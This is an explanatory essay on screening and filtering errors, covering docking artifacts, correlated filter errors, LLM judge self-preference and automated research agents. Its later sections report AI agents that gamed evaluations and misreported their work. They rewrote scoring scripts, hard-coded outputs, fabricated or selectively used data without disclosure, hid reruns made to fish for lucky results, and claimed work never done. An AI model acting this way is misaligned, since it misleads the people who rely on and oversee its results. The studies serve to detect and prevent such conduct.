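*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports that a billion-molecule screen outperformed a smaller one, contrary to what the argument so far suggests. The researchers docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down penicillin and related antibiotics, and tested 1,521 new molecules in the laboratory. An earlier screen of 99 million molecules had led to 44 tests. The hit rate from the larger library was twice as high, and the inhibitors were more potent and more varied in structure.

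*Virtual screening. Validated*, a chemist's commentary on the study, reports that five of the 44 molecules tested in the smaller screen were active (11.4%), compared with 290 of the 1,296 tested from the top 1% by score in the larger one (22.4%). The small sample weakens this comparison, since five hits in 44 tests are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 25%. Comparing lists of equal length is fairer, because a list of 1,296 has to reach further down the ranking. It also gives stronger evidence, since picking only 44 molecules from the larger screen would have given 21 hits (47.7%), and the gap between 21 hits and five is hard to attribute to luck.

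The team also drew smaller samples from its own results and found that the hit rate settled only once a sample included several hundred molecules. If the true rate is 22.4%, a laboratory that tests 44 molecules will usually get a figure between 10% and 35%, while one that tests 400 will usually get between 18% and 27%. The commentary concludes that chemists should test more than 100. Many published comparisons of docking methods are based on a few dozen tests, so a difference of ten percentage points between methods may be due to chance.

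An even larger screen against the same enzyme continued the trend. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, searched a library of 13.2 billion molecules using a method called ChemSTEP. It docks a random sample first, then repeatedly docks the molecules most similar to those that scored well, so it finds most of the high scorers after docking a small fraction of the library. The team compared 187 tested molecules from this search with the 187 top-scoring tested molecules from the 1.7-billion screen. The larger search yielded 27 strong inhibitors, compared with 11 from the smaller one, and its most potent inhibitor was almost four times as strong.

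Results for a second target are less clear. Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, docked 7 million molecules and later 2.6 billion against a receptor involved in inflammation. The hit rate was about 17% both times, with six hits in 34 tests and 49 in 290. The larger library gave much stronger hits, the best of which bound at least 14 times as tightly as the best from the smaller one. Size may still have affected the hit rate, because Rachman and colleagues call the smaller screen underpowered and the two screens used different structures of the receptor. But the results show that a larger search can improve the quality of the hits without visibly raising their share.

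### Where artifacts take over

The two sets of results fit together once the position of the tested molecules is expressed as a fraction of the library. According to Mailhot and colleagues, a cutoff near the top 1 in 100,000 gave the best hit rates in three earlier screens, and in their experience artifacts start to appear above the top 1 in a million. A fixed list of 100 moves into that zone as the library grows:

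| Library size | The top 100 as a fraction of the library | Molecules in the top 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 99 million | 1 in 990,000 | 99 |
| 1.3 billion | 1 in 13 million | 1,300 |
| 13.2 billion | 1 in 132 million | 13,200 |

In a library of 10 million, the top 100 are the top 1 in 100,000. A larger library improves the list up to about 10 million. At 1.3 billion, the size of the σ2 screen, the top 100 are well within the range where artifacts collect. The boundaries are rules of thumb based on a few targets, and another scoring method would have its own.

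If every artifact outranks every genuine candidate, artifacts could fill the shortlist once the number of candidates searched reaches roughly the length of the list divided by the artifact rate. At an artifact rate of 0.001%, that is 10 million candidates for a list of 100 and 150 million for a list of 1,500.

By that formula, the AmpC screen of 1.7 billion molecules would have contained 17,000 artifacts, more than ten times the number of molecules tested, yet hundreds of the tested molecules worked. Artifacts may have been rarer for this target, but the chemists had also removed some before testing. AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules, so the team considered only those for synthesis. Mailhot and colleagues note that most of the few molecules without a negative charge in that screen's top-scoring group were artifacts. The chemists also filtered the candidates, inspected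 them by eye, and tested molecules across a broad range of scores. In the 13.2-billion screen, Mailhot and colleagues deliberately set their cutoff at the top 1 in 250,000, which left 50,165 molecules. After further filters and inspection, they chose molecules from across that group and tested 241.

A larger search should improve a shortlist when most high scores reflect real quality and people can remove artifacts using knowledge that the score doesn't include. If someone instead takes a fixed number of candidates straight from the top of a single ranking, a larger search will eventually make the list worse. Good results on a small pool are weak evidence that this won't happen with a larger one, because the small pool may not contain any artifacts.

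Lyu and colleagues suspect that most kinds of library screening have this problem, including laboratory and genetic screens. Aletheia's valid answers to unintended readings of the Erdős problems resemble artifacts, since the filter failed to catch them too, but they were common. A larger run on similar problems would not have raised their share, because the agent's checker approves or rejects answers without ranking them for a list of fixed length. Artifacts may also be much more common than in a catalogue if the generator learns to produce whatever the filter scores highly.

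### Picking further down the list

Lyu and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which is to pick candidates from across the ranking instead of taking them all from the very top. They divided the ranking into five ranges (1–100, 101–1,000, 1,001–10,000, 10,001–100,000 and 100,001–1,000,000) and picked 20 molecules at random from each. In their simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of artifacts among the 100 picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

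It works because each range is about ten times as wide as the one before. In the worst case, all the artifacts sit at the top. If there are 100 of them, they fill the first range and take up 20 of the 100 tests. If there are 1,000, they take up 40, and if there are 10,000, they take up 60. Each tenfold increase in artifacts takes up only 20 more tests, whereas in a list taken from the top, the first 100 artifacts would take up all 100.

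The drawback is a lower average score among the genuine candidates. Lyu and colleagues argue that this matters little in a billion-molecule screen, where the top million may have nearly the same scores and hundreds of thousands of molecules may lie on the plateau where the hit rate no longer rises. That isn't true of every target. For AmpC, the plateau starts at about the top 1 in 250,000, or rank 6,800 in a library of 1.7 billion, so 40 of the 100 picks, those from the two lowest ranges, would come from below it. The ranges also have to suit the size of the library, because in a library of only a million, the lowest range would consist of the worst-ranked 90% of molecules.

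Spreading the picks across the ranking also helps reveal artifacts. If 8 of 20 molecules from the second range work and none of the 20 from the first do, something is wrong at the top of the ranking. Testing only the top range would have produced no hits and suggested that the whole screen had failed. Twenty tests per range are enough to detect a difference that large, but not a modest one.

Another remedy is to rescore the best candidates with a different method, which may not share the first one's flaws. *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) reports a test of this on the 1.7-billion-molecule AmpC screen by a team that included Brian Shoichet, a co-author of the 2023 paper. The two methods gave markedly different scores for 268 of the more than 1,400 molecules already tested, and 262 of those 268 had shown no activity. So even in the screen that had doubled the hit rate, a little under a fifth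 of the tested molecules were suspected artifacts.

The team then chose 128 high-scoring molecules that nobody had tried. Before testing, the second method flagged 39 of them as likely artifacts, and none of those worked. Of the other 89, 51 worked, so discarding the flagged molecules would have raised the share that worked from 40% to 57%. The 38 unflagged failures are consistent with Lyu and colleagues' caveat that these remedies deal with rare artifacts and leave ordinary scoring errors in place.

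A second score can also reject good candidates. When the team applied the same method to screens against nine other targets, it flagged 7% to 19% of the top molecules, and for three of the targets these included one potent molecule. A method that takes more computing isn't always better. The team tested two that took more than the original second method on the 128 AmpC molecules. One caught 37 of the 39 artifacts without rejecting any real inhibitors, while the other caught at most 24 and wrongly flagged nine real inhibitors.

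## Does it matter that the generator and the filter are the same system?

Using the same system for both jobs matters if the filter misses the kinds of mistake the generator makes. This is likely when one model does both, but it can also happen with two models from different companies. The value of a second check depends largely on how many of the first one's mistakes it catches, whoever built it. In the AmpC docking test, the second scoring method caught about half of the first method's mistakes.

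### A second filter for the 10,000 candidates

The filter in the earlier example reduced 10,000 candidates to a shortlist of 90 good ones and 990 bad ones, a precision of 8.3%. Suppose the shortlist goes through a second filter with the same pass rates, 90% for good candidates and 10% for bad ones. If its errors are independent of the first filter's, it passes 81 of the 90 good candidates and 99 of the 990 bad ones. Precision rises to 45%, but nine more good candidates are rejected. A third filter with the same pass rates and independent errors would raise precision to 88%.

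If the second filter makes exactly the same errors as the first, all 1,080 candidates pass again and precision stays at 8.3%. The filters' individual pass rates don't show which case applies, because each filter alone rejects 90% of bad candidates in both. In either case, a developer could truthfully report that two filters had approved everything on the list.

The 45% figure assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether a candidate is good or bad, knowing one filter's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. The two filters will still often agree across the whole pool, because both tend to pass good candidates and reject bad ones. That agreement is harmless. The damage comes when both filters pass the same bad candidate. If their errors are independent, a bad candidate has a 1% chance (10% of 10%) of passing both.

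Most real pairs of filters fall somewhere between the two cases. Let r be the correlation between the two verdicts among candidates of the same quality. As before, t is the share of good candidates that pass each filter and f is the share of bad ones. Then t² + r × t(1 − t) of the good candidates pass both filters, and f² + r × f(1 − f) of the bad ones do:

| Correlation r | Good candidates passing both | Bad candidates passing both | Precision |
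|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 188 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 83 | 277 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 545 | 14% |
| 1 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

A correlation of just 0.1 removes 40% of the improvement.

Even unrelated filters can make the same mistakes, because some bad candidates are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 990 of the 9,900 bad candidates are hard to spot, and that each filter passes 55% of those but only 5% of the rest. Each filter still passes 10% of bad candidates overall. But two filters built by unrelated teams would both pass about 322 bad candidates, nearly all of them hard to spot, and precision would be 20% instead of the 45% expected if their errors were independent. The fatal error in Aletheia's answer to problem 7 of First Proof may have been of this kind, since a model from another company also struggled to identify it. Because using filters from different makers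 doesn't guarantee independent errors, people have to test both filters on candidates whose quality they already know.

### Molecules optimized against a classifier

In this arithmetic, the filter doesn't affect what the generator produces, but in many design programs it does. In *goal-directed generation*, a program proposes molecules, gets a score for each, and adjusts its proposals to raise the score. If the scoring model overrates some kind of molecule, the program may shift its proposals toward that kind.

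*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) tested for this with three classifiers. Each was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each predict whether a molecule will act on a certain protein. A molecule's score was the share of trees that predicted yes. The team split a data set of known molecules in half and trained one classifier on the first half to steer the search. They trained one control on the same half with a different random seed, and another on the other half. Chemists usually treat such classifiers as interchangeable, so a molecule that scores well on one should score well on all three.

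As the search went on, the steering classifier's score rose while the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues saw this with three generation methods and three target proteins. They concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of that particular classifier or its training data. The generated molecules also resembled the steering classifier's half of the data more than the other half, which seemed to support this conclusion. The team proposed stopping the search when the control scores stop rising.

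Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap but disputed its cause. The original conclusion assumed that the three classifiers agreed about ordinary molecules, which nobody had checked. To check this, they set aside a tenth of each data set before training, added close chemical variants to get smoother estimates, and compared the classifiers' scores. The classifiers already disagreed on these molecules. Among those that the steering classifier scored highest, its scores differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, from those of the control trained on other data. For one protein, EGFR, the best ordinary molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the steering classifier and below 0.2 on that control. A generator that just found more molecules like these, without exploiting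 anything, would therefore also produce a large gap.

They then calculated the range of control scores to expect if this ordinary disagreement were the whole explanation. The control scores from the searches never fell below that range. For two of the three proteins, ordinary high-scoring molecules had the same resemblance to the steering classifier's half of the data.

Finally, Langevin and colleagues ran the generators on two tasks where the classifiers did agree about ordinary molecules. For one task, they used a more uniform data set and divided similar molecules evenly between the halves. For the other, they kept one of the original data sets but changed the forests' settings to make them less sensitive to chance patterns. The gap largely disappeared. But they had also started the searches from the molecules they had set aside instead of a random sample from a large public database,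 so the improvement could come from either change.

The original experiment shows that the score steering a search can be much higher than the score a nearly identical classifier would give, but it doesn't show why. The reply shows that disagreement among the classifiers is enough to explain the gap. This doesn't rule out exploitation by the generators, and Langevin and colleagues concede that generators may still exploit the classifiers. For the original data sets, the reply's explanation seems more likely. Each set held between 667 and 842 molecules, and one had only 40 active ones, so the classifiers had little to learn from. Their highest scores were probably unreliable before any search began, which would make the gap largely a case of the winner's curse.

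The two explanations call for different precautions. If optimization itself spoils a good classifier, a team has to watch control scores during the search. If the classifier was poor from the start, the team can find out beforehand by comparing a few classifiers on ordinary molecules. It is sensible to do both when there is enough data, but holding back half of a small data set for a control weakens the classifier that guides the search.

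Neither team made any of the molecules, so every score in the dispute is a prediction. Agreement between classifiers is also weak evidence that a molecule is good. Even in the tasks where the control scores kept up, Langevin and colleagues found that the generators produced some structures that no medicinal chemist would want.

### Protein designs tested in the laboratory

Protein designers have run similar comparisons and then measured which designs work. *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information* (Li, Vlachos and Bryant, 2025) describes EvoBind2, a program that designs peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, to bind to a chosen protein. The program starts with a random sequence and changes one amino acid at a time. After each change, a modified version of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts protein structures, predicts how the peptide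 will sit against its target. The program gives better scores to confident predictions in which the peptide lies close to the target. It keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this for 1,000 rounds.

AlphaFold2 both steers the generator and scores the results, so the search can end at a sequence that the network wrongly rates as a binder. To catch such cases, Li and colleagues ran the finished designs through AlphaFold-Multimer, a related network that predicts complexes of several proteins. A design gets a poor score if this network's prediction has low confidence or places the peptide somewhere else.

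The researchers tested the check on one target, a form of the enzyme ribonuclease. For each length from 8 to 20 amino acids, they made one peptide that both the design network and AlphaFold-Multimer rated well. Five of these 13 peptides bound to the target with at least micromolar strength. They also made 13 peptides that the design network rated well but AlphaFold-Multimer rated poorly, and two of those bound.

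Li and colleagues describe this as a 2.5-fold improvement, but the numbers are too small to support that. If the second network's output made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 38% of the time. The paper's main text gives five binders in the favoured group, but a figure caption gives six. With six, the chance would be about 20%, which is still weak evidence.

Li and colleagues reasoned that two networks trained separately on different data would be unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. By the main text's count, the networks did so for eight of the 13 peptides. Both are AlphaFold models, so some shared errors are to be expected. The extra check also rejected good designs. At a length of 14 amino acids, the peptide it rejected bound well and the one it approved showed no measurable binding. At 15 amino acids, it judged both peptides correctly, and the one it approved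 was the strongest binder in the study.

Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023), in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, combined a generator and a filter that work on different principles. They generated about 2 million designs for each of four targets with Rosetta, which designs proteins by calculating physical energies, such as those of hydrogen bonds and electrical attraction. They then selected about 15,000 designs per target with physical filters and about 5,000 with AlphaFold2, and tested all the selected designs in yeast.

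For two of the targets, the success rate among the AlphaFold2 picks was 8 and 30 times as high as among the others. For the other two, AlphaFold2 found working binders and the physical filters found none. These ratios are rough, because each target had between one and 17 successes in total, and even with the better filter fewer than 1% of designs worked. (That can't be compared with EvoBind2's 38%, since the targets and the kinds of molecule were different.)

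The physical filters were closely related to the generator, so the comparison resembles one between self-checking and outside checking. One result from an earlier set of about a million tested designs supports that reading. Rosetta's energy for the designed protein on its own barely separated binders from non-binders. Bennett and colleagues were not surprised, because the designers had already used that energy as a strict filter when choosing the starting structures, and using it again added little. But Rosetta's estimate of binding energy remained useful even though the designers had also relied on it heavily, so reusing a score doesn't always make it worthless.

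AlphaFold2 may also have done better simply because it is more accurate with any generator. Separating the effects of accuracy and independence would take an experiment that pairs several generators with several filters. Bennett and colleagues came close when they replaced Rosetta's sequence design with ProteinMPNN, a neural network, and kept AlphaFold2 as the filter. The success rate stayed about the same, so a neural filter can work on a neural generator's designs, at least when the filter's score hasn't steered the generator through a thousand rounds, as it did in EvoBind2.

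### Do language models favour their own answers?

A language model that grades its own work may rate its answer above equally good answers from other models, which researchers call *self-preference*. It may also miss an error because whatever caused the error also affects its grading. Using another company's model as the judge removes self-preference, but it doesn't help with errors that both companies' models make.

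Measurements of self-preference disagree, partly because many of them mix the two problems. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent effects. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The effect appeared in all eight models, ranging from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

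The comparison holds the answer fixed, so a model can't appear biased just by writing better answers. The bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names, so hiding them doesn't fix it. Removing the list of grading criteria left the bias almost unchanged.

How much the bias matters can depend on whether the filter uses a fixed score or a ranking. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. As a filter, Terra would therefore judge its own answers harshly if everything above a fixed score passed, but very generously if only the top two answers passed.

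Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so nobody can say whether the models or their outside judges were closer to the truth. The measure also can't distinguish favouritism from consistency. If a model learned the wrong dose for a drug in training, it will write that dose and then rank answers containing it highly, whoever wrote them.

When a program can check an output, researchers can tell whether a judge's favorable verdict is wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether outputs met criteria of this kind, such as passing a software test or containing no commas. They measured how often the judges marked failed criteria as met. On a set of coding problems, GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models. The ratio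 was between 1.7 and 1.8 for two Claude models and about 1, which means no self-preference, for two of the Gemma models. On the simpler instructions, only two of the 12 models showed a statistically clear effect.

GPT-5's high ratio could arise without favouritism. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of the coding problems, at 97%. The bugs left in a strong model's code are mostly ones it failed to notice while writing, whereas it may easily spot the cruder bugs in a weaker model's code. This would be just as bad as favouritism for someone relying on GPT-5 to check its own programs.

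Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate the two explanations with a control. They measured how strongly a judge preferred its own answer when that answer was worse than a reference answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured again. Any preference that remains after the swap can't be self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the measured effect remained. On questions from a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being the better one, and other models' wrong answers about 43%.

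Most of what earlier studies called self-preference was probably poor judgement on hard questions. The remaining tenth was real self-preference, and larger models tended to show more of it. All of these models are now old, and the proportions may differ for current ones. The result doesn't make self-checking much safer, because a judge that favours wrong answers from any source still lets them through. It suggests that a more accurate judge would help more than an equally weak one from another company.

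At least one study of newer models found no self-preference on average. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose 20 items from a fixed list of 200 story elements. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. The average was also not significant in a statistical model that included all ten judges and let the effect vary between them. But the effect varied a lot, so some judges may still favor their own selections.

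Labels did affect the scores. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had scored about equally and described each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Scores were about 0.4 points higher with the "your own selection" label, whether or not it was true, and the difference was in the same direction for all ten judges. In the medical study, however, naming the models slightly reduced the bias. This may be because a model doesn't connect its product name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Asking a model to check "your solution" may therefore add a bias that neutral wording would avoid.

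This experiment had no right answers, so it can't show whether a model misses its own factual errors. A model's familiarity with its own output also doesn't always make it lenient. In an audit of clinical notes, described later, the model that proposed the errors judged them more harshly than a competing model did.

### Errors that different models share

A study of hiring found both self-preference and shared preferences among AI evaluators. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score the letters. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, self-preference was small. It reached 0.22 points on a ten-point scale for DeepSeek V4 Flash and was practically zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. The shared preferences were more striking. When the evaluators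 saw only the letters, they largely agreed on which model had written the best one for a given candidate, with an average rank correlation of 0.63. Pagan and colleagues attribute much of this agreement to features such as readability and how closely a letter matches the job advertisement.

An employer who switched to another company's evaluator would avoid the self-preference but not most of the preferences that evaluators share. The correlation fell to 0.27 when the evaluators had the CV, which suggests that style matters less when they have better evidence. Even so, in the worst pairing of writing models, about two of every 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to a weaker candidate because of which model wrote their letter.

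The best evidence on factual errors comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers can check whether two models that are both wrong picked the same wrong option. If each chose at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models match much more often than that. Having the same developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on one data set and 2.2 on another. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers, so although they make fewer mistakes, those mistakes are more likely to get past another accurate model.

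How similarly two models behave can matter more than whether the same company made them. *Who Judges Matters* cites a 2025 finding that judges favour models that behave like them, which would extend the problem beyond official model families.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more recent and more extreme figure. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A filter could answer each question itself and approve a candidate answer if the two match. If it were wrong on 30% of the questions that the generator got wrong, and the two matched by chance on a third of those, it would approve 10% of the wrong answers. If they matched on 87%, it would approve 26%.

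Voting didn't solve this. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the vote includes weaker models and using the best one requires knowing in advance which it is. But if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The study also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. That seems too generous, because on questions with four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

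Panels help with errors that models don't share. When Pombal and colleagues had five models from different families vote on the simple instructions, self-preference fell and accuracy rose or stayed the same, though some bias remained. But a vote can't supply information that none of the models has. Aletheia's generator and checker both misread Erdős problems because neither had information about the website's conventions, and a checker from another company would have lacked it too.

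Shared errors can also mislead people who try to measure what a panel adds. Beale (2026), in *Quantifying how AI Panels improve precision*, had five AI systems score 200 company directors for hypothetical board positions. The systems' scores had an average correlation of about 0.55. From that correlation, Beale estimates that a single system picking the top 20% would have a precision of about 64%, and a panel of five about 80%. But the study had no outside measure of who was suitable, so it used a weighted average of the five systems' own scores. If all five overrated the same unsuitable director, the calculation would count that director as a correct choice. Beale acknowledges this and says the formula gives an upper bound, because it assumes that the systems are independent and have no bias in common.

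## What has gone wrong when the system also did the validation?

Automated research systems, like Beale's panel, can end up judged by their own scores. They propose a method, program it, test it, and choose which results go into a paper. If the test results influence that choice, they are no longer an independent check on it.

### Swapped test scores

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out machine-learning projects and write them up. They invented a task so that no language model could have seen it in training. Each item is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Each system has to develop a method that learns the rule from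 examples.

Researchers normally split such examples into three sets. They train a method on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how the chosen version will do on new examples. If they choose by test score instead, the winner's curse inflates the score they report. If five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the best of the five will score, on average, about half a percentage point too high on a test set of 10,000 examples and about 2.4 points too high on one of 500.

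For each system, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects and took five candidates from the logs of each. A candidate is a complete experiment with its plan, code and results. The five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They gave these candidates to the part of the system that picks the most promising one. Then they inverted the test scores and changed nothing else, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. They repeated each choice ten times per project, which gave 200 choices in each column below.

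| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that did not use test scores would have chosen the same way both times. The AI Scientist v2 went from never picking the fifth candidate to picking it about half the time. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, and it still picked the first candidate most often.

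Part of the shift may have a more innocent explanation. A method that does well in validation and badly on the test looks broken, and a careful researcher might also set it aside. But a system avoiding such mismatches should have favored the third candidate, the only one whose test rank still matched its other ranks, and The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate even less often than before.

### Undisclosed data

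In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems peeked at the test answers. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked, but both sometimes scored higher than that by changing the data. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or made up its own data set. Three of those runs reported 100% accuracy and a fourth reported 97.5%. Agent Laboratory changed the data in one of these ways in two of 20 runs. Neither of the resulting papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers did so only some of the time.

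Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems chose benchmarks, offering them 20 data sets of varying difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy data and usually took the first four data sets on the list.

More recent models still invent data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gives AI systems research tasks in which the only honest answer is that the work can't be done. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that all seven models tested fabricated data when the real data were missing, and differed only in whether they disclosed it. Removing the explicit pressure to finish the task made undisclosed fabrication much rarer but did not stop the models from fabricating data.

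### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find such faults when acting as an auditor. The results don't show how well people would do. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. They planted some of the faults by editing the code and logs. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

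Even then it caught 78% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would have it.

Access to the logs also doesn't guarantee that an auditor will notice what matters in them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research agent whose final report left out a warning that it had used the same validation data for both model selection and final evaluation. All three AI auditors missed the omission.

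### Newer research agents

Luo and colleagues' two systems used models that are now old. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a technique for training language models. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its own. After Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns and adjusted for the slower training that Sol's method caused, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Fable 5 achieved none.

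Picking lucky results is even easier in statistical analysis. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero. At the usual threshold, an analysis fixed in advance would find a "significant" effect in such data about 5% of the time. When asked for one compelling, defensible finding, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. The highest rate among the four was 98%. An agent could reach such rates without faking anything, by running many independent analyses and reporting the best one. With 15 analyses, it would have a significant result 54% of the time, and with 41, 88% of the time.

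Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that works because people can reset an agent and run it again. They rerun the agent on random subsets of the data and measure how often it picks the same analysis. Then they measure how often it does so on only the subsets where that analysis looks at least as favorable as it did originally. The selection multiplier, λ, is the second frequency divided by the first. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the true effect is zero. By Bayes' rule, that chance is λ × p given that the agent picked this analysis. So if an agent is twice as likely to pick an analysis when it looks this favorable as it is overall, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

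In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down close to 5%. On real data, the agents varied. GPT-6 Luna had a multiplier of 2.42 in a study of immigration and support for welfare, although it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time on data from a well-known economics paper.

Agents also misjudge results partway through a project, and then build on their mistakes. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of 310 experiments on speeding up the training of a language model and 150 on chip design. In the language model experiments, only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements beat the best result so far, and later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. In chip design, the figures were 29% and 52%. The agents' verdicts in chip design were nearly useless, because the results they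 read as improvements were real improvements about as often as the results on which they gave no verdict (29% and 31%).

Finished papers contain many such errors. Nine agents wrote 135 papers for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open problems from US national laboratories, and 114 failed an integrity check. Usually, the paper claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers they found unsupported were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A filter that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these.

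The figure of 114 depends on which language model did the grading. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first had. They didn't determine which model's verdicts were closer to an expert's.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) did not find this behavior. In its two case studies, reviewers saw no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up in favor of negative results, although seven of 11 respondents had expected them to cherry-pick. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents report selectively, but they show that it isn't inevitable.

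### Taking the test away from the agent

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first let agents score their own work. They gave an agent the published code and data for 12 scientific machine-learning tasks, asked it to improve the results, and accepted the score it returned. On five tasks the agent gamed the evaluation, for example by reporting results for only a favorable part of the test set, rewriting the scoring script, or hard-coding the desired outputs.

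The main study withheld the test data from the research agents. A separate agent ran the finished models on the test set, and an auditor agent checked the logs for misconduct. Four research agents worked on 25 tasks, and the auditor flagged none of the runs. On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one research agent beat the best published result.

The auditor was itself an AI, so it could have flagged nothing because it missed the cheating. To check, Zhong and colleagues had three different agents audit half the runs again and got the same result. Auditors from all three model families also caught every known case from the pilot. But Zhong and colleagues had also fixed the unclear data splits and incomplete scripts that had made gaming easier in the pilot, so separating the roles can't explain all of the improvement.

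*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a similar case. An agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the claims held up when checked. Its claims matched its results only after the developers built verification into the system. Results also have to be checked before people choose the best ones. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the highest-scoring runs were disproportionately likely to have broken the rules. Selecting only the top scores would therefore favor runs that broke the rules, much as selecting the top of a docking list favors artifacts.

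### A-Lab and the known compounds

A physical experiment can also be a weak check if the system interprets its own measurements. The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Its developers' paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), originally reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Models trained on the scientific literature proposed the ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed, heated and ground the powders.

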